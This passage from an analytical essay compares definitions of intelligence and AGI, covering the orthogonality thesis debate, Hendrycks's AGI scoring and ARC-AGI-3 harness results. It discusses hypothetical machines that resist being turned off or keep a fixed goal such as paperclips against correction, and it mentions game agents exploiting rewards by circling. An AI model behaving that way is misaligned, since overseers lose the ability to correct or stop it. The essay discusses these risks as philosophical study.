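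He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine the goal they choose.

The argument relies on Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A program that can check all 4,096 of the courier's routes can find the longest as easily as the shortest, by reversing one comparison. If intelligence included wisdom about what is worth wanting, an intelligent agent would not devote itself to counting sand, and the thesis would be false by definition.

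Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to separate intelligence from rationality. Parfit imagines a man who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and Bostrom's argument requires only that skill. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* avoids the ambiguity of the word "intelligence" by using "efficiency" instead.

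Real skills depend more on the goal than a complete search does. In Chollet's map example, people are good at finding short routes and bad at finding long ones, so their skill at finding means depends partly on the end. A capable system may therefore not be as capable when given a different goal. This doesn't refute Bostrom, since a different system could be good at finding long routes.

### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

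Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that Bostrom's sense of intelligence is too narrow for how he and others use it. The orthogonality thesis is one of two premises in a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. The other is that people may build superintelligent machines, which would far exceed humans in virtually every field and be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon say that this second premise concerns general intelligence, while the thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving a given goal.

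Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with chess. An adult playing a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A chess program considers only moves, and to become dangerous it would have to reason about things outside the game, as Omohundro's robot does. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can do this would not also consider whether winning at chess is worth it.

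Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a superintelligent Go program might have. Supporters of the extinction argument expect the program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could reflect on its goal but would rarely change it, because it would judge any new goal by its present one, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will usually keep making paperclips.

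Sometimes a machine can best achieve its current goal by adopting a different one. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser should agree, because that results in more paperclips than refusing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses such cases to distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version, which these cases refute, holds that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. The weak version holds only that they can be combined in some environment.

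Häggström responds to the list of thoughts that intelligence also involves avoiding false beliefs, so a more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the belief that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false when the choice doesn't affect the game. But that reading of "better" assumes that there is no standard of value beyond the agent's own goal, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute.

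Häggström acknowledges that his argument would mostly fail if three things were true: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't claim to have disproved them. He also admits that assuming a machine with a stable final goal is slightly circular.

The last of the three is the weakest. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral facts. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right involves some motivation to do it. Dung argues that even if internalism is true, it wouldn't protect us. Internalists accept that a professor can write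 brilliant papers on ethics without caring about behaving well, but they deny that such a professor is making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same of a machine that agreed that killing was wrong and then killed everyone.

Müller and Cannon are still right that people reconsider their goals and sometimes change them. Dung suggests that the human counterparts of final goals are drives such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That is not quite right, since some people fast to death for a cause. Häggström thinks that people change goals because they don't clearly know what they want, and that a paperclip maximiser would have no such confusion.

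Both replies describe a machine that already has one clear final goal. They show that such a machine could be superb at planning and still keep that goal, which is enough for the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it. They leave open whether the capable machines people build will have clear final goals. A system with many loosely ordered aims might revise them through reflection, much as people do.

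### What training can tell us

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that very few combinations of goal and high intelligence are impossible. The second is that an intelligent system is about equally likely to have any goal. The first claim could be true even if every machine people built had one of a handful of goals.

Dung's evidence for the thesis comes from reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to excel at almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing the game as intended, and their skill did not make that goal more sensible. But these are narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether engineers could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world problems using whichever reward they chose. If only some rewards produce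 broad ability, then having that ability indirectly limits which goals a system can have.

Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation may depend on the same abilities as learning to respond to the features relevant to knowledge. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung answers that understanding morality still doesn't entail caring about it. This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligent machine must be moral, but if Railton is right, some outcomes of training could still be more likely than others.

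*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* goes further and calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Animals notice and remember what they need, so their goals shape their intelligence. This supports the claim that a learner needs some values to direct its attention, but it doesn't show that those values must be good or include survival. A machine that learned to find iron, wire and factories because it wanted paperclips would also have an intelligence shaped by its values.

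Häggström, crediting a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, imagines an agent's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the agent reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but at only one point if intelligence leads to an objective morality. An intermediate possibility is that there are a few dozen such points, in which case designers would have to start the machine near a good one.

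### How the definitions bear on the thesis

Each definition gives its own answer to whether a highly intelligent system can have any final goal:

| Definition | Final goals it allows |
|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Only the pursuit of reward, but the reward can be for almost anything |
| Optimization power | Any goal that ranks outcomes consistently |
| Bounded optimality | Any goal that a utility function can express |
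| Wang's adaptation | Any starting goal, though derived goals may drift away from it |
| Thórisson's version | Any goal, but a system that can't change its goals ranks lower |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | Any goal that leads the system to master the evaluator's tasks |
| Prediction | Any goal, as long as the forecasts are accurate |
| Chen's prediction and gain | Any goal that is the system's own |
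| Weinbaum and Veitas's individuation | No fixed goal, because goals form along with the system |
| Survival as a final goal | Only survival |
| Survival as an ability | Any goal |

Bostrom's thesis fits optimization power and bounded optimality best. It fits universal intelligence less well than is often claimed. It matches Legg and Hutter's verbal definition, which Müller and Cannon cite as an example of the instrumental view, but it doesn't quite match their formula. An agent that plans as well as AIXI but cares only about counting sand would not try to win in an environment that rewards winning at chess, so it would get a low score, unless it expected winning to help it count sand later. The formula thus measures planning skill only in agents that already want the reward or have some reason to act as if they did.

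The survival definition conflicts with the thesis if it requires survival as a final goal. By that standard, the sand counter would not qualify as intelligent even if it protected itself for centuries in order to go on counting. The disagreement is only about the word "intelligent", because everyone can agree on what the machine would do. Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, by contrast, is a prediction about behaviour, so its truth does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

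Much of Bostrom's dispute with Müller and Cannon is verbal in the same way. If general intelligence includes the ability to judge goals well, a brilliant planner with a foolish goal lacks part of it, but its plans will work just as well. The remaining factual question is whether machines that can plan across the whole world, trained by the methods people actually use, will abandon the goals their training gave them. Researchers could study this by training systems of increasing breadth on the same odd reward, then giving them the chance to reflect and choose another goal. If broader systems regularly gave up very different starting goals for similar new ones, that would support Müller and Cannon's expectation, though a brilliant machine whose goal is to count sand might still be possible.

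## What the definitions say about the same systems

A brilliant planner with a foolish goal is intelligent by some definitions and not by others, as are more ordinary systems. The next table applies six definitions to a thermostat, a bacterium, a chess program, a giant look-up table, AIXI and a language model agent of 2026. The look-up table is imaginary and lists a good action for every history an agent could meet in a very long life. The language model agent is a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, connected to software that lets it take actions and keep notes. Nobody has calculated most of these scores, so the entries are estimates based on how each definition works.

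| System | Universal intelligence | Optimization power per joule | Wang's adaptation | Chollet's skill acquisition | Prediction | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very low | High in its one task | None | None | None | None |
| Bacterium | Very low | High in a few tasks | Very little | Very little | Very little | High |
| Chess program | Very low | High in chess | None | None | Only in chess | None |
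| Look-up table | Very high | Depends on what counts | None | None | None | Depends on its entries |
| AIXI | The highest possible | Zero | Does not qualify | Probably high | Close to the best possible | Depends on its rewards |
| Language model agent | Unknown, but well above the chess program | Low in simple tasks | Partial | Uncertain | High for text | Uncertain |

The bacterium and AIXI get nearly opposite ratings under the two definitions, mainly because the definitions assume different goals. The survival view measures every system by a single goal, survival, which bacteria achieve very well. Universal intelligence measures how well a system does whatever each environment rewards, and a bacterium can do hardly any of those things. AIXI can do nearly all of them, but it avoids death only if its rewards make life worth more than zero.

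The thermostat scores well only when its optimization power is divided by the resources it uses. Suppose a room could settle in any of 32 temperature bands, and the thermostat keeps it in the preferred one, which is 5 bits of optimization power. If its electronics use 50 joules in an evening, it achieves 0.1 bits per joule. A language model agent that uses 20,000 joules to reach a one-in-a-million outcome achieves about 20 bits, or 0.001 bits per joule. But if we also count the 50 million joules of gas that the boiler burns, the thermostat's score drops to a ten-millionth of a bit per joule. Yudkowsky would exclude the thermostat anyway, because he requires a system to work in many domains.

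The chess program scores badly under all three definitions. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence gives chess a tiny weight, Wang requires a system to accept unfamiliar tasks, and Chollet gives no credit for skill that engineers built in. The definitions disagree more about the look-up table. Legg and Hutter's measure rates it highly because it acts well everywhere, while Wang's and Chollet's definitions rate it low because it has learned nothing.

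How well AIXI does depends on which resources we count. It does well if we count only information, because it learns a lot from little data. But it needs infinite computation, so its performance per joule is zero. Wang also excludes AIXI because of its infinite computation, since a system with unlimited time never has to decide what to leave out.

The language model agent is the hardest to classify. Its users set its goals and can change them with every request, and survival is not usually among them. It was trained on an enormous amount of text. By Chollet's measure, that text counts as prior knowledge if we start with the finished model and as experience if we start with the untrained one, and either lowers its score. The agent adapts in Wang's sense while it works on a task, but afterward what it has learned may remain only in notes that the surrounding software saves.

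### The well-educated adult

A different approach takes people as the standard and tests machines on everything people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth.

Hendrycks and colleagues make their definition measurable by using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over many decades by giving people many tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten areas worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means the system has reached general intelligence.

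| Area | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
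| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognising, reasoning about and creating images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and another is to work out an unstated sorting rule after being told whether each guess was right. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, and let anyone test a system by hand with the best evaluations available at the time. They leave out physical skills and specialised job skills, and say the score doesn't directly predict how much work a system could automate.

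Unlike an IQ test, this method doesn't assume that a machine strong in one ability will be strong in others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a difference that an IQ score would hide.

The total still depends on the weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues made equal to emphasise breadth. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 points each and the other seven areas shared the remaining 40 equally, GPT-5 would score 74. If those three counted for only 5 points each, it would score between 48 and 49. A high total can also hide a serious gap. With equal weights, a system that cannot form lasting memories could score 90. Both objections apply less to the threshold of 100, since a system must get full marks in every area to reach it, whatever the weights.

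In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) objects to any standard of "human level". People differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities into one standard. People are also specialised, since they fail at large calculations that are trivial for a machine. Specifying a well-educated adult and ten areas answers the complaint about vagueness, but the choice of areas still reflects how abilities happen to vary among people. A machine might have an important ability that no human test measures.

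The tester sets every task in the framework. Even in the planning tasks, the system has to produce a sequence of actions that leads to a specific goal. A system could therefore get 100 points without choosing a goal or doing anything to keep itself running.

### One model with two scores

GPT-5's lowest mark was for storing new memories. A more recent test, ARC-AGI-3, shows how much can depend on whether memory is part of the model or part of the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series that grew out of Chollet's definition, and it consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win.

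The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, recruited about 500 members of the public and set the standard for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. It reports that humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two results for the same model, each obtained with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises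 long histories.

Those two figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of the six settings that ARC Prize tested show the pattern:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
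| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing the reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Sol got its score with the Standard harness, much of the difference may not come from the models.

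OpenAI had already shown how large the effect could be. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

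So it isn't clear whether the test measures the trained network alone, the network with its memory, or the network with its memory and tools. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a setup where it could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

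In Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent is a policy, which maps whole histories to actions, so anything that affects what the agent remembers is part of the agent. Astra with one harness and Astra with the other are therefore two agents, and the second is better at these games. This conclusion may be unwelcome to people who want to rate models by themselves.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. This fits his formula, because a harness with hints about the games would add to the system's prior knowledge, while a general memory feature adds nothing about any particular game. He accepts that comparisons may be less fair when companies use different settings, as long as testers report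 the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. That seems demanding, since human players can remember the reasoning behind their moves. The adapter score is more useful to someone deciding whether to use Astra, because customers can use the same memory features. A researcher who wants to know how well a model decides what is worth writing down would learn more from the Standard score.

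### Whether Astra is as efficient as a person

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about 52 per cent fewer per level on average. If efficiency means needing little experience, Astra was more efficient than the median person on this test.

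If efficiency means using little money or energy, people probably did better. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's run cost $17,332, enough to pay for about 1,360 attempts at that rate, and the public set has only 25 games. ARC Prize also estimates that powering a human brain for one attempt would use less than a tenth of a cent of electricity. Neither the definition nor the test specifies which kind of efficiency counts.

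ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the real world's complexity. Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, takes a similar position in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the system impressive but disputes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's claim that it is AGI. Marcus expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and thinks the key question is how robust Astra's models of unfamiliar games are.

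The goals in ARC-AGI-3 are harder to classify than those in the well-educated adult test. A player has to discover the aim of each game, much as a rat has to discover what earns food. But the designers chose the aim and decided that using fewer actions is better. OpenAI says models are not told how they will be scored, so a model that explores more than necessary may be doing badly at a goal it wasn't told about.

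### General for which tasks

Marcus's doubt about real-world tasks raises a wider problem, which is that a system can be general over one collection of tasks and narrow over another. Majumdar argues that generality exists only relative to such a collection. In Majumdar's formal version, a task τ consists of an environment and a rule for scoring what happens in it. If μ is the probability of each task and B is a limit on resources, then

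generality of agent A = average of Π(τ, A; B), over tasks τ drawn from μ

Here Π is the agent's performance on the task within the limit. Calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the class of tasks, their probabilities, the measure of performance and the resources. Majumdar concludes that claims of generality without these details are undefined rather than false.

Rankings by universal intelligence also depend on probabilities, so the choice of reference machine can reverse them. Majumdar adds that even a very small change in the tasks can mean an agent no longer counts as AGI, because it may fall off a "cliff" into tasks it can't do.

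If a system must succeed at 95 per cent of tasks to count as general, one that succeeds at 96 per cent qualifies. If two in every hundred tasks are then switched from ones it can do to ones it can't, its average falls by only two points, to 94 per cent, but it no longer qualifies. When scores lie between 0 and 1, replacing a given share of the tasks can never change the average by more than that share. This kind of change is a good reason to distrust yes-or-no verdicts near a threshold, but not the score.

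A change can also be small because every task changes slightly. If all the questions are reworded, each stays close to the original, but a system that relied on the old wording might fail them all, and its average would drop from 96 to 0. Testers can look for this by varying the tasks, although they can't try every variation.

Majumdar's other main result is that no computable procedure can recognise AGI in every case. It relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For any program P, one can build an agent that first runs P and then behaves like a capable general agent if and only if P stops. A procedure that recognised every general agent could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

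This agent may wait for ever before its first action. If every task has a deadline and there are finitely many tasks, an examiner can test the agent on all of them. When there are too many to try in practice, the examiner can test a random sample. A system that passes 300 tasks drawn at random probably has a failure rate below 1 per cent on that mix, since a system that failed one task in a hundred would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time.

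The theorem rules out a perfect certificate of generality. Majumdar infers that it makes no sense to plan for a machine that repeatedly improves itself and certifies its own generality, but a machine could still test its successors on samples, as people test machines now, and accept some risk of error.

### A contested concept

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives a reason to expect disputes about general intelligence to continue even after people have named their tasks and measures. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept, which competent people go on disputing because it combines description with praise or blame. People can agree on every fact about a painting, for instance, and still disagree about whether it is art. Gallie took his examples from politics, art and morality.

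Aguilera Briones claims only that general intelligence partly fits this pattern. The term expresses approval, covers several abilities and changes as new cases appear, and the rival groups know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the groups to recognise a shared example, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. Wang, Chollet and Hendrycks all start from human beings, the obvious candidate, but Weinbaum and Veitas consider natural evolution the clearest case of general intelligence, so not everyone shares even this example.

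Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones applies several types of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was supported only under a definition based on task performance, and not under Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' test or Chollet's definition based on skill acquisition. Under an economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that the systems could replace workers. Under a sixth position, whether a system is AGI should not be treated as a yes-or-no question.

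Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and says others would need to repeat the exercise. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The best score it included on an ARC test was 24 per cent, by a 2025 competition entry, and Astra has since done far better on a newer ARC test. New results can therefore change what a single definition implies, but they haven't produced agreement, since even ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI.

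A simpler explanation for the disagreement may be that people are using one term for different things, as with probability in Carnap's example. They could instead say that Astra needs few actions in new games, and leave open how well it remembers a story a week later. Marcus and Brockman could probably agree on much of that description. They would still have a reason to argue about the name, because calling a system AGI can affect a company's value, its contracts and the rules it has to follow. Better definitions can clear up the confusion over the term, but not the conflict of interests.

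### A profile instead of a definition

One response is to publish several measures instead of a single verdict. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, do this for the word "agent", which has similar problems. They separate interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time, and collect existing measures for each. A profile of intelligence could report success across tasks, the experience needed to learn new ones, the computation used and the rate of fatal errors.

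A profile sometimes ranks systems without anyone choosing weights. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' areas, so it comes out ahead however much each area counts. When two systems have different strengths, a profile leaves them unranked. ARC Prize's leaderboard has an example from three tests based on the same idea of intelligence:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
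|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |

Inkling is slightly better than DeepSeek on the first two tests, which are not interactive, and DeepSeek is better on the games. An average would put Inkling first, but it would not show that both are very poor at games that Astra can nearly always win.

The more measures a profile has, the less often it ranks one system clearly above another. If ten measures were unrelated, one system would beat the other on all ten in only about 1 in 512 comparisons. In practice, abilities tend to improve together, so clear rankings are more common than this, but they become rarer as systems specialise.

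A single measure within a profile can also hide a choice of weights. Lassiter and Bent describe a standard score for navigation. An agent that fails to reach its destination scores 0, and one that arrives scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took. An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary averages 0.5. So does one that takes the shortest route but arrives only half the time, though a hospital that needed medicines delivered would not consider the two equal.

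A profile would also give up some of what Carnap wanted from an exact concept. Wang's definition gives an engineer a reason to build a system that can revise all its beliefs, and Legg and Hutter's makes it possible to prove which agent is best. A list of separate scores supports neither, because it doesn't explain why those abilities belong together. This hardly matters for comparing products or finding weaknesses, where a profile is the better choice. But a legislator who wants a rule to apply only to highly capable systems still needs a threshold, and has to decide how strength in one ability offsets weakness in another.
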